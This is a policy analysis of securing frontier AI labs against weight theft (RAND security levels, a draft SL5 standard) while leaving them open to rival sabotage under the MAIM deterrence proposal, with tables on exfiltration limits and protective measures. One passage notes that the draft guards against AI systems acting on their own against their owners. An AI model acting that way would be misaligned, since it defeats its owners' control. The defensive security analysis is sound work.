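# Securing AI labs against theft while leaving them open to rival strikes

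## Two conflicting demands on the same buildings

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. They depend on a small number of very large buildings to do so. Security engineers and some AI researchers want those buildings guarded well enough to defeat the intelligence services of a rival state. A conflicting demand comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of the AI data company Scale AI. It proposes that AI sites stay within reach of a rival's sabotage and weapons, so that no state dares to use AI to seek dominance over the others.

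### What a thief copies and what an attacker breaks

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, which engineers call weights. To produce an answer, software turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer by layer. Training sets the weights. A program has the model predict pieces of text, measures how wrong each prediction is, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without repeating the training.

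The weights are normally kept inside a data centre, but Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that some lab researchers still had copies on their own hardware and laptops.

An AI model is expensive to make, but its file is small. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized disk. A network connection of ten gigabits per second, common in data centres, can move that much in about 27 minutes. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. Research secrets, such as a better training method, take up even less space, and Thiergart pointed out that a few lines of code can be enough. According to the US indictment, one Google engineer took AI code from the company by pasting it into the notes application on a work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them.

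Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, wired together and working in step for weeks or months. A single copy of the finished model runs on far fewer, but serving millions of customers, or setting thousands of copies to work on research, again takes a building full of chips. The site needs substations and power lines to supply the chips, and rows of cooling equipment because they turn nearly all that electricity into heat. Satellites can photograph all of this equipment.

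Theft is copying weights or research secrets without permission, and it leaves the project running. Sabotage damages or degrades the project, whether the saboteur is an insider, a hacker or an air force. A site is strikable if a rival state could find it and has weapons that could disable it. Hardening uses burial, blast protection or air defence to make a site survive attack. Concealment only makes a site hard to find, and spare copies of the weights only reduce what the owner loses if a building is destroyed. Theft security covers measures that stop information leaving, such as guards, vetting, shielded rooms and cutting network connections. In principle, a company could adopt all of them in a building that one missile would destroy.

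### The demand for security

The call for labs that could withstand state spies reached a wide audience on 4 June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, released the book-length manuscript *Situational Awareness*. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, thought the manuscript's forecast of human-level AI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The exact date affects the urgency of the manuscript's security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, but not its argument.

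Aschenbrenner starts from the premise that a model is "just a large file of numbers on a server". A rival who copies the file catches up at once, however much the owner spent on it. He worried most about the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, just as its owner was about to use it to develop its successors. The thief could immediately do the same, the owner would lose its lead, and both sides would race ahead with no time for safety work.

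He had some evidence that labs were unready. Google DeepMind had published a scale of security levels from 0 to 4 and admitted to being at 0. States had a long record of hacking phones using only a phone number, reading secrets from the electromagnetic emissions of equipment, and breaking into a nuclear weapons programme that had no network connection to the outside world. The chapter is also a polemic. It gives no evidence that any state had copied a frontier model's weights, and its claim that private companies could never keep China out without government help relies on one unnamed expert's estimate.

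As a remedy, he proposed air-gapped data centres with physical security equal to that of the most secure military bases, including fortifications and an on-site response team. Research staff would be vetted, constantly monitored, and work in SCIFs, rooms or buildings the US government builds to prevent eavesdropping on secrets. Running any code would require several people's approval. He wanted the same protection for data centres that only run finished models, because they also hold the weights. He replied to companies that feared the slowdown that secret research at 90% of its former speed gives a country a bigger advantage than full-speed research that a rival steals.

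Engineers have since tried to turn this kind of demand into specifications. The Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, is named after the top level of a scale that the research institute RAND published in 2024. The scale runs from protection against amateurs (SL1) to protection against the top operations of the most capable states (SL5). According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project aims to give US labs the option of SL5, which they could switch on within three to six months of deciding to. The institute, which houses the project, expects that on the present path labs will automate AI research before they reach that level. Labs do not publish their security levels, but Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, guessed informally in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards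 SL3. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, wants the US government to make this a national programme, partly because AI is making weaker hackers more dangerous.

The task force's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main case is a lab close to fully automated AI research, and it uses the labs' own forecasts to show that this is near. OpenAI expected automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive thought AI might be one or two years from building its successor by itself. The contributors thanked in the draft include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, with a warning that this does not necessarily mean they endorse it. Senior security staff at two leading labs have therefore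 worked on the goal, but it is much less clear whether their companies will pay for it or accept slower research.

Advocates of securing the labs want to prevent sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart cited the risk of sabotage when answering the objection that guarding weights is pointless if China catches up anyway. She argued that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, a lab that loses weeks to an attack might never recover its position, and that the United States could not accept being that vulnerable. The draft standard therefore aims to protect the integrity and availability of models in addition to their secrecy.

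### The demand for exposure

Hendrycks and his co-authors, writing in March 2025, regard that same vulnerability as useful. They start from the position of a government watching a rival state push towards superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. The rival would probably get there through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next. If the rival loses control of the process, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain weapons that cancel everyone else's defences, such as sensors that reveal the position of nuclear submarines or a missile shield good enough to make retaliation hopeless. The watching government has reason to fear for its survival in either case, and it cannot rely on promises of good behaviour.

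Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state would act against a rival's bid for AI dominance rather than wait, and point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state refrains from bidding for AI dominance because it expects rivals to disable any attempt. They present MAIM both as a description of the current situation and as a condition governments should preserve. A reader can accept the first claim without the second.

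The means of attack form an escalation ladder, an ordered series of steps from mild to severe:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies read a developer's workplace messages, break into staff phones and watch facilities, to find out what the project is doing and where it is weak.
2. Covert sabotage. Planted or blackmailed insiders tamper with weights, training data or chip factories, while hackers make chips fail more often or quietly spoil a training run. The paper's comparison is Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment. Its diagram of the ladder puts stealing the weights on this rung too.
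3. Overt cyberattack. Hackers delete code, or go for a data centre's cooling system or the power plant that feeds it, and the victim can see that an attack has happened.
4. Kinetic attack, meaning physical force against the data centre or its power supply. The authors think this step is probably unnecessary.
5. Broader hostilities, such as attacks on many data centres at once or threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

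The second rung has the advantage of being hard to detect, because nobody can predict exactly how a large training run will turn out. The owner of a disappointing model may never know whether bad luck, a software fault or an enemy caused the result. The paper also calls for governments to discuss the ladder openly, since a state that recognises a limited cyberattack as a warning is less likely to treat it as the start of a war.

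Data centres, the targets on the fourth rung, have turned out to be easy to hit. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) also describes attacks in the Gulf. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, and the Yandex sites mattered because Russian daily life runs on the company's cloud services. Bombing a nuclear power's data centre in peacetime to stop a training run would be a different sort of decision.

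Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that an owner could simply bury a data centre to protect it from strikes. They write that no current defence stops hypersonic missiles from reaching a data centre above ground, but that building one underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling it would be difficult, and adding ten times as many chips later would be close to impossible. Hackers and insiders could still get in, and a rival would have years to interfere with construction.

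### Deterrence by denial

Nuclear deterrence works mostly by punishment, meaning that an attacker may succeed but will then suffer retaliation. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, and MAIM is mainly of this kind. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. They add that it can work even if the victim never learns who did the damage, because the prospect of losing the project is the deterrent.

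Some simple algebra shows why hardening could undermine deterrence. Say a project costs C, would be worth V to the state if it succeeded, and has a probability p of surviving until it is finished. Leaving punishment aside, the project is worth attempting only if pV is greater than C, which means p must be greater than C/V. A government that values dominance at twenty times the cost of the project will go ahead if the chance of survival is above 5%. Rivals therefore have to be very good at sabotage to deter it, and even modest fortification could defeat deterrence by raising p from 3% to 10%. These figures are invented, but a larger V lowers the threshold, and the paper itself describes the prize as enormous. Theft lowers V instead, because an owner whose working AI is copied still has it but no longer has it alone.

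### The call for limits on fortification

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missile defence. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might strike first and survive the retaliation, or its enemy, fearing this, might strike before the defences were ready. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, they agreed to keep such defences very limited, deliberately leaving both countries open to attack. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

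Hendrycks and colleagues propose something similar for AI in a single sentence: "Formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications help keep the standoff steady." They do not say what would count as a fortification, who would check, or what would follow a breach. Although they think burial is impractical, they want these understandings because, they say, rumours of it alone could convince a government that its rival was about to make a bid. Hendrycks and Khoja later advised states against hardening that others could see as "a drastic escalation". They wrote that if a state hardened its project anyway and refused to negotiate, its rivals could take this as confirmation of belligerent intent.

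No states have agreed to any such limit. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to both governments' statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November their presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The US Treasury secretary's account of that meeting, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), also covers chips and trade but contains nothing about how either country may build or defend its data centres. The US government doesn't seem eager for such rules either.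 President Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two governments could at least use the incident channel to ask about a suspicious building site.

### Where the demands collide

Suppose a US company follows the security advice in full. It builds its next data centre on a remote site, behind fences and thick walls, with armed guards and a response force. It shields the rooms against eavesdropping, disconnects the network from the outside world and turns away visitors. An analyst in Beijing, looking at satellite pictures, sees a closed compound with military protection going up around the country's most powerful AI project. In the pictures, walls meant to stop spies look like walls meant to stop missiles. The analyst's government has been told to read hardening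 as a sign of hostile intent. If rumours of fortification are enough to unsettle the standoff, these pictures should worry that government much more.

Some theft security also obstructs sabotage, so better information about a lab's defenses would not resolve the conflict. An air gap that protects the weights from theft also keeps out hackers who want to sabotage the project. Vetting that catches an employee who plans to copy a model may also catch one who plans to corrupt it. As a lab's security improves, a rival has fewer options short of bombing, until the rival must either bomb the site or let the project go ahead. That is a bad outcome for a policy proposed in the hope that nobody will need to bomb anything.

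Weak security also fails to solve the problem, because an insider or hacker with enough access to damage the weights can often copy them. A lab that stays open to covert sabotage may therefore lose its model to the state it hopes to restrain, or to less scrupulous buyers. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves ask states to keep weights away from terrorists, though they doubt that companies can keep out a superpower.

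Can a company build a site that protects its model weights from theft but leaves the machines open to a rival's strike? And could the rival tell from the outside that the site meets both conditions?

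## What the highest security levels require of a building

Aschenbrenner wanted AI data centres to have fortifications and a response team on site. If keeping out state spies takes that, a company would have to build something close to a bunker, and the building couldn't be both secure against theft and open to a rival's strike. Security specialists have written two detailed specifications that require less. They include armed guards, shielded rooms and machines with no link to the internet, but nothing that would help a building survive a missile.

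### Five attackers and five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five levels of protection against theft, each by the attacker it should stop. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of AI companies. They collected 38 ways of stealing weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees, and had the experts estimate how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method.

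| Level | Attacker it should stop | What RAND assumes the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but much more access |
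| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure and access developed over decades |

RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. A lab therefore needs SL5 only if a rival state makes stealing the lab's weights one of its few highest priorities. Anyone who expects AI to decide which country dominates the others will think that likely.

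The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder attackers of the highest class. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". The list of SL5 measures is the researchers' best synthesis of conflicting advice, and nobody has tested it against attackers of that class.

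### From locked doors to armed guards

Each level includes everything in the levels below it, and most of the measures concern passwords, software and staff. At SL1, RAND accepts the guarded data centres that ordinary cloud companies already run. At SL2, only authorised people may enter, the site keeps a record of visitors, and the lab's offices have cameras, alarms and guards.

SL3 is the first level that affects the floor plan. Anyone walking from a public space to the machines must pass at least two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints. Guards sweep the premises for intruders frequently, for example every hour, and for unauthorised devices about once a month. The lab either provides its own guards or hires a high-end security firm, instead of relying on the building's owner.

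At SL4, where the attacker is an intelligence agency, guards and electronic systems watch every route to the machines at all times. No single person or pair can get in without someone else's approval, and every entry is recorded both digitally and in a paper logbook. Nobody may bring a phone, laptop or USB stick near the equipment. Computers give off radio waves and sound, and their power use fluctuates, so an eavesdropper can sometimes work out an encryption key from these signals. As simple precautions, the machines can't share a room with untrusted equipment, be visible through a window or stand near a thin wall with strangers on the other side. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these conditions.

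SL5 adds multiple armed guards around the clock. Even authorised people may not work with the system alone. Staff inspect every device about once a week for drill holes, swapped cables and bugs. The protection has to equal what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. The building must therefore follow the construction rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), though it does not need government accreditation.

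At SL5, the weights can be kept in one of two places. The first is a network with no connection to the outside world, which RAND expects labs to use for training and for research that needs direct access to the weights. The second is a tamper-proof hardware module that can run or fine-tune a model but cannot output its weights. Customers would use models running in these modules, so an SL5 lab could still sell its product. In 2024, RAND knew of no existing module of this kind.

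### Armed robbers and soldiers

Two of the 38 ways of stealing weights involve force. In an armed break-in, trained agents might drug the guards or use violence. RAND's example is the fourth break-in in two years at a Chicago data centre, where robbers incapacitated the guard and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars. In a military takeover, soldiers seize the whole facility. This would not be very difficult for a state, whose forces train for harder targets, but it would come at enormous cost and probably provoke retaliation. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent soldiers into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

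RAND lists soldiers as a threat, but no measure at any of its security levels aims to hold off an army. The armed guards at SL5, the top level, could deal with robbers and perhaps delay a commando team. The report omits defences against an army partly because it covers only steps that AI companies can take themselves, and leaves out what governments might do.

If soldiers did capture an SL5 site, encryption and tamper-proof hardware would be the main obstacles to getting the weights. The lab keeps no backup method for recovering its keys, so if a key is lost, the data it encrypts is permanently unreadable. RAND wants the modules that hold the weights to resist advanced physical attacks, but it isn't clear how strong they should be, because RAND cites "Security Level 6" of a US federal standard that has only four levels. These measures make it harder to steal a working model, but they don't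 protect the machines from an attacker who only wants to destroy them.

### The draft standard for SL5

Version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard (Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026) begins to turn the top of the scale into a building specification. Their June update has 43 controls in ten families. The attacker is the same as in the last row of the table, but the range of motives is wider. A state might want to acquire an AI that can do AI research by itself, or to prevent a rival from having one. RAND's levels deal only with the first motive.

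Everything with network access to protected information must be inside what the draft calls a Red Zone, a space built to the rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound, sealed even where pipes and air ducts pass through. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must not open. Metal shielding keeps radio signals in, and separate power conditioning stops spies from learning anything by measuring the current. All equipment is connected by cable, and wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed.

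People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, where sensors check that nobody has slipped in behind someone else. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. The lab investigates these staff itself, using a questionnaire modelled on the government's and interviews with people who know them, and screens them again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to defend against a state, and they list whether labs would need government help as an open question.

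Sensors cover every entrance and detect movement inside. After an alarm, responders must arrive within 5 minutes if secret material is accessible outside locked containers, or within 15 minutes if staff lock it in government-approved containers whenever they leave. The five-minute limit would presumably apply to a data centre, because running computers can't be locked in such containers. A remote site would therefore need guards on the premises, since the police would seldom arrive in time. The draft doesn't specify who responds or how they are armed.

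The weights get another layer of isolation inside the Red Zone. Training runs and any other work that touches the weights directly take place in a Weight Enclave, a separate network that runs only code the lab has tested and signed. Programmers can't experiment there interactively. The racks have their own shielding, which cuts the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and no network may link one enclave directly to another. Large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted disks.

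Thiergart and colleagues admit that this last rule might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites, as companies with scattered data centres might want to do. One speculative workaround is to carry each day's updates between sites on disks. Without it, a lab that followed the draft would have to do each of its largest training runs at one site, which would be awkward for the lab and would give a rival a single target to strike.

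### Theft alone, or sabotage as well

How much of the SCIF rulebook applies to a lab depends on the threats it wants to guard against. Thiergart and colleagues describe one subset of the rules for labs that prioritize preventing the theft of weights and encryption keys, and another for labs that also worry about sabotage, the theft of research secrets, or AI systems acting on their own against their owners. This distinction may be the most useful part of the draft for a government that wants rivals' labs to stay vulnerable, because it means a company can aim for SL5 against thieves without promising to withstand saboteurs. But the draft doesn't yet sort the individual rules into the two subsets, so readers can't tell which walls or alarms a building secured only against theft could do without.

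The draft's general goals, however, include availability, which means that the system keeps working when its owner needs it. Destroying a data centre would defeat that goal, so a lab that promised availability against an attacker with the resources of a superpower would eventually have to consider bombing. RAND's approach is nearly the opposite. At SL5, a lab must keep its security rules even if the system is down, and would lose data permanently rather than keep a spare key.

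So far the draft doesn't go in that direction. Its few provisions on keeping the system running, such as having several sources for critical components, deal with ordinary failures and unreliable suppliers. Two related questions are still open: how to provide backups for encryption equipment that cuts the connection when it fails, and how to separate the power and cooling that different Red Zones share.

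Neither RAND nor Thiergart and colleagues ask for burial, blast-resistant walls, air defence or soldiers. The omission is significant in the draft standard because version 0.1 covers only what a lab must plan years ahead because it can't add it later, and its first example is the construction of facilities. A decision to put a data centre underground would belong at the top of such a list. The draft's description of Red Zones as "physically hardened environments" refers to walls that resist intruders and eavesdroppers, though the phrase could alarm a foreign reader.

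SL5 as it stands therefore describes a well-guarded private site, not a military fortress. That could change, since Thiergart and colleagues expect to refine the draft significantly and think AI data centres may need their own extra construction rules. If a later version included protection against explosions, a lab could no longer claim that building to SL5 had nothing to do with surviving an attack.

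### How slowly the weights can leave

Some of the strongest protection against theft can't be seen from outside the building. RAND assumes that a skilled enough attacker will eventually get into the system, and proposes limiting the outgoing bandwidth so that large files are too slow to steal. An attacker could copy out a frontier model in minutes over a fast connection, but would need years over a slow enough one.

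The suggested limits on outgoing data differ by level. At SL3, researchers may run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, as long as the results leave through a restricted channel, for example one limited to 400 kilobytes an hour, or roughly 110 bytes a second. (RAND gives this as about 100 bits a second, apparently meaning bytes.) At SL4, hardware enforces a limit on all the protected site's continuous connections combined, which might be 5% of the size of the weights per year. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network by any route.

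A thief doesn't need a perfect copy. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a one-terabyte model to 250 gigabytes, and models compressed this far still perform decently. The times below are calculated by division.

| Limit suggested by RAND | Output allowed per year | Full copy (1 TB) | Compressed copy (250 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 71 years |
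| SL4: 5% of the weights a year | 50 GB | 20 years | 5 years |
| SL5: 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 20 months | 5 months |

The three numbers limit different things, which is why the highest level seems to allow the fastest theft. The SL3 figure is only an example, and it applies to one type of channel, while a lab at that level may have others. As an alternative, RAND suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. A spy who controlled all 50 could remove a compressed copy in five months, far faster than the 1% a year that RAND recommends as a total in the same passage.

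The SL4 figure applies to a line that is always open. Software watches the traffic for anything unusual, but people do not approve each message, so the protection has to come from limiting the line's speed. At that limit, a compressed copy takes five years to steal. If the lab calculates the 5% from the compressed size, as RAND advises for such limits, the compressed copy also takes 20 years, by which time few models will be worth stealing.

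At SL5, the isolated network has no open line out. Exports are supposed to be rare, and several people must review and approve each one, so 50 gigabytes a month is the most they may let through. The data leaves on a disc or similar device that holds at most a hundredth of the model, which is 10 gigabytes in this example. To steal even the compressed copy, a spy would have to get 25 full discs past the reviewers, at no more than five a month. This protection depends on reviewers who can recognise disguised weights, and a spy might recruit one of them, but the theft would still be much harder than the table suggests.

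The experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they would be incredibly useful and barely affect normal work, while others expected them to be ineffective and severely disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues adopt a hardware limit for Weight Enclaves but give no number, leaving each lab to work it out from the size of its models and the attackers it expects. To save capacity, a lab could remove the model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answers, or send summaries of experiments instead of the raw data. Output limits work only while models are much larger than the results people need from them, so they will not protect small models if those become dangerous.

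A limit on outgoing data can't protect research secrets, because they are far too small. Under the SL3 example, a researcher could send out 400 kilobytes in one hour, enough for the text of a fairly long book.

### Who has to work in the shielded rooms

Under the SL5 plan proposed by Nevo, who led RAND's study, only vetted people needed to run a highly secure data centre could physically enter it. The minority of staff who need unrestricted access to the weights would work in isolated rooms, and the rest would use the models through interfaces that limit what comes out. Companies might well refuse SL5 if it meant moving every engineer into a windowless room without a phone. RAND's figures for SL3 give an idea of how many people would need access to the weights: at most 50 with direct access on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies.

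The draft standard would probably put more people behind shielding. Its secure network includes offices (the example is San Francisco) as well as data centres, and every place where someone can log on to it must be a Red Zone. Staff could do other work elsewhere, but the lab develops its protected models on this network, so many researchers would spend much of their time in Red Zones.

Protecting ideas as well as weights raises the number further. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are valuable because better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They are also in people's heads, chat messages and notebooks, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. At the top two levels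 of this scale, labs would need isolated and shielded facilities, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights would. They note that a lab can choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its ideas. A company that did so could keep most of its staff in ordinary offices, but it would lose some ideas to spies.

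### A government-owned site

The military appears in one proposal for reaching SL5. Nevo wants the White House to coordinate a national sprint of two to three years, covering chips, software, staff, facilities and joint security operations. The sprint is meant to give the United States the option of SL5 without forcing companies to use it immediately. He writes that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a leading state's highest-priority operations.

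The building programme has three stages. First, government agencies would study whether they could convert existing sites and what a new one would require. Then the Defense or Energy Department would support small pilot sites that run finished models but don't do the main training. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model that proved after training to be too important to leave where it was. Finally, the government and companies would together build full-scale SL5 data centres for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and partnerships like those that run the Energy Department's national laboratories would operate them.

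The Defense Department would be responsible for physical security at these sites, and intelligence agencies for catching spies. Nevo does not say whether the Defense Department would post soldiers there or only contribute military expertise to the planning. The programme is meant to prevent sabotage as well as theft, and includes quarterly exercises in which government teams try to break in, both physically and online. A rival would have more reason to worry about such a site than about a private one with the same physical security, because the government that owned it would have an army and could at any time add the air defences and reinforced walls that SL5 itself does not require.

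### Where the labs are now

In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3. That may have been generous, because a lab at SL2 keeps its weights only on servers, not on laptops like the ones she mentioned in the same talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were also guessing when they wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures at the lower levels of the scale for research secrets.

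The companies' public commitments gave little sign that they were moving quickly towards the highest security levels. When Nevo examined them, Google DeepMind planned SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level isn't designed to stop a crime syndicate or a disloyal employee, let alone a state. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo attributes this to competition, because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't, and to the fact that most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

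No lab could have reached SL5 when the draft standard came out, even if it was willing to pay. Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial AI chips lacked some of the necessary protection. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, relied on a separate processor to keep other software out of their memory, and the makers of such chips did not claim that the chips could withstand physical attack. It takes years to design new security features into a chip or to construct a shielded building. The task force hopes to have SL5 ready for labs by 2028 or 2029, about when OpenAI expected to have the automated researchers that SL5 is supposed to protect.

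## Which protections stop a thief but not a missile

Three hypothetical AI sites differ in what they can keep out. The first is an SL5 building in open desert. Its weights sit on an isolated network behind shielded walls, and guards search everyone who leaves. The best hackers in the world would need years to get a copy out, but a single large missile would wreck the building. The second is an ordinary lab inside a mountain. No conventional missile can reach its machine halls, but its servers are on the internet behind weak passwords, and a foreign hacker could copy the weights in an afternoon. The third is buried like the second and secured like the first, so it keeps out both thieves and missiles.

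A site can also be neither buried nor secure against theft, and today's labs are closer to that than to any of the other three combinations. Some measures may protect against both theft and attack, but since all four combinations are possible, an observer who learns that a site is safe from thieves still doesn't know whether it would survive an attack.

The mountain lab also shows that survival depends on the kind of attack. Rock doesn't stop a hacker from deleting code or spoiling a training run. Some of what the lab needs is also outside the rock, because power has to get in and heat has to get out. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, quotes a Carnegie Endowment analyst who said that a data centre can go fully offline if it loses some of its chillers. Bombing the cooling equipment outside the mountain might stop the work for months, though the chips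 and the weights would survive.

Security specialists also distinguish between the two properties. RAND limited its five levels to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and explicitly excluded protecting a model's integrity and availability. In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), its later design for sites that run finished models, RAND adds integrity to secrecy but still doesn't promise availability. Thiergart and colleagues do promise availability, but the attacks they list are insiders, tampered supplies, physical intrusion, network hacking, eavesdropping on signals and harmful inputs to the AI, and don't include any from the air.

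Iran's attacks in the Gulf in March 2026 directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone landed near another in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power. Kahn points out that the fences, access controls and cameras at most data centres are there to stop a person on the ground. Those measures gave no protection against drones.

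### Measures and threats

The table below rates twelve protective measures against seven threats. The ratings are judgements based on how each measure works, not findings by RAND or anyone else. "Strong" means the measure, if well run, removes the usual ways of carrying out the attack. "Partial" means it removes some of them or limits the damage, and a dash means it has little or no effect.

Remote theft includes hacking and eavesdropping from outside the building. Covert sabotage means secretly damaging the work through an insider, a tampered part or corrupted data. Cyberattack here means openly deleting code or shutting down equipment.

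| Measure | Remote theft | Insider theft | Covert sabotage | Cyberattack | Armed raid | Drone | Heavy missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Partial | Partial | Partial | – | Partial | – | – |
| Output limits | Strong | Partial | – | – | – | – | – |
| Air gap | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong | – | – | – |
| Vetting and two-person rules | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | – | – | – |
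| Armed guards | – | Partial | Partial | – | Strong | – | – |
| SCIF walls and shielding | Partial | Partial | Partial | – | Partial | – | – |
| Counter-drone defence | Partial | – | – | – | – | Strong | – |
| Air and missile defence | – | – | – | – | – | Partial | Partial |
| Shallow burial | Partial | – | – | – | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Deep burial | Partial | – | – | – | Partial | Strong | Strong |
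| Spare power and cooling | – | – | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | – |
| Remote siting | Partial | – | – | – | Partial | Partial | – |

Encryption scrambles the weights, so a hacker, an employee or a raider who carries off a disk has nothing useful without the key. But a machine has to unscramble the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the machine then may be able to read them. Some forms of encryption also let the lab detect whether someone has altered a file, which exposes some sabotage, but encryption doesn't make a file any harder to delete.

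Output limits, which cap how much data can leave a lab's network, come closest to protecting against theft and nothing else. They stop a thief from copying a huge file over the network, but they don't make any kind of destruction harder, since a saboteur only has to send in a few harmful commands. They also don't stop an employee from trying to walk out with a disk.

An air gap cuts off hackers who want to delete the weights as well as those who want to copy them. It also stops an employee from uploading files, though not from carrying them out of the building. Harmful code can still get in on a disk or inside new equipment, so an air gap only partly prevents covert sabotage. Hackers can also attack the power plant that feeds the site without crossing the gap.

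Vetting and two-person rules are the main protection against malicious employees. Two-person rules also hinder outside hackers, because a hacker with one stolen account can't approve a large transfer or a mass deletion. Neither measure catches sabotage that arrives through a supplier.

Guards search people for disks and tools and fight off raiders, but they can't see what is happening on the network. SCIF walls and shielding block eavesdroppers outside and hidden transmitters inside, and they also keep intruders away from the equipment and slow a raid. Walls and shielding do little against drones, because a data centre's cooling units and generators usually stand outside the walls.

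Counter-drone defences, such as jammers, nets and short-range interceptors, also keep away drones that carry cameras or listening equipment. Air and missile defence is useful only against things that fly, and it can't stop all of those. Large numbers of cheap drones can overwhelm it, and Hendrycks and colleagues think nothing currently stops hypersonic missiles.

Burying the machine halls muffles their radio signals and leaves raiders few ways in. A few metres of soil stop fragments and small warheads, but only deep rock reliably stops weapons designed to destroy bunkers. Neither protects the cooling and power equipment on the surface. Burial also doesn't reduce the harm a hacker or a dishonest employee can do.

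Operators install spare power and cooling mainly to cope with ordinary breakdowns. Lee (2025) explains in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* that the industry grades data centres in four tiers of resilience. Spare equipment can also keep the work going after someone tampers with a pump, hacks a power plant or hits one chiller with a drone. It does not help after a heavy missile hits the machine hall, because no working computers are left to power and cool.

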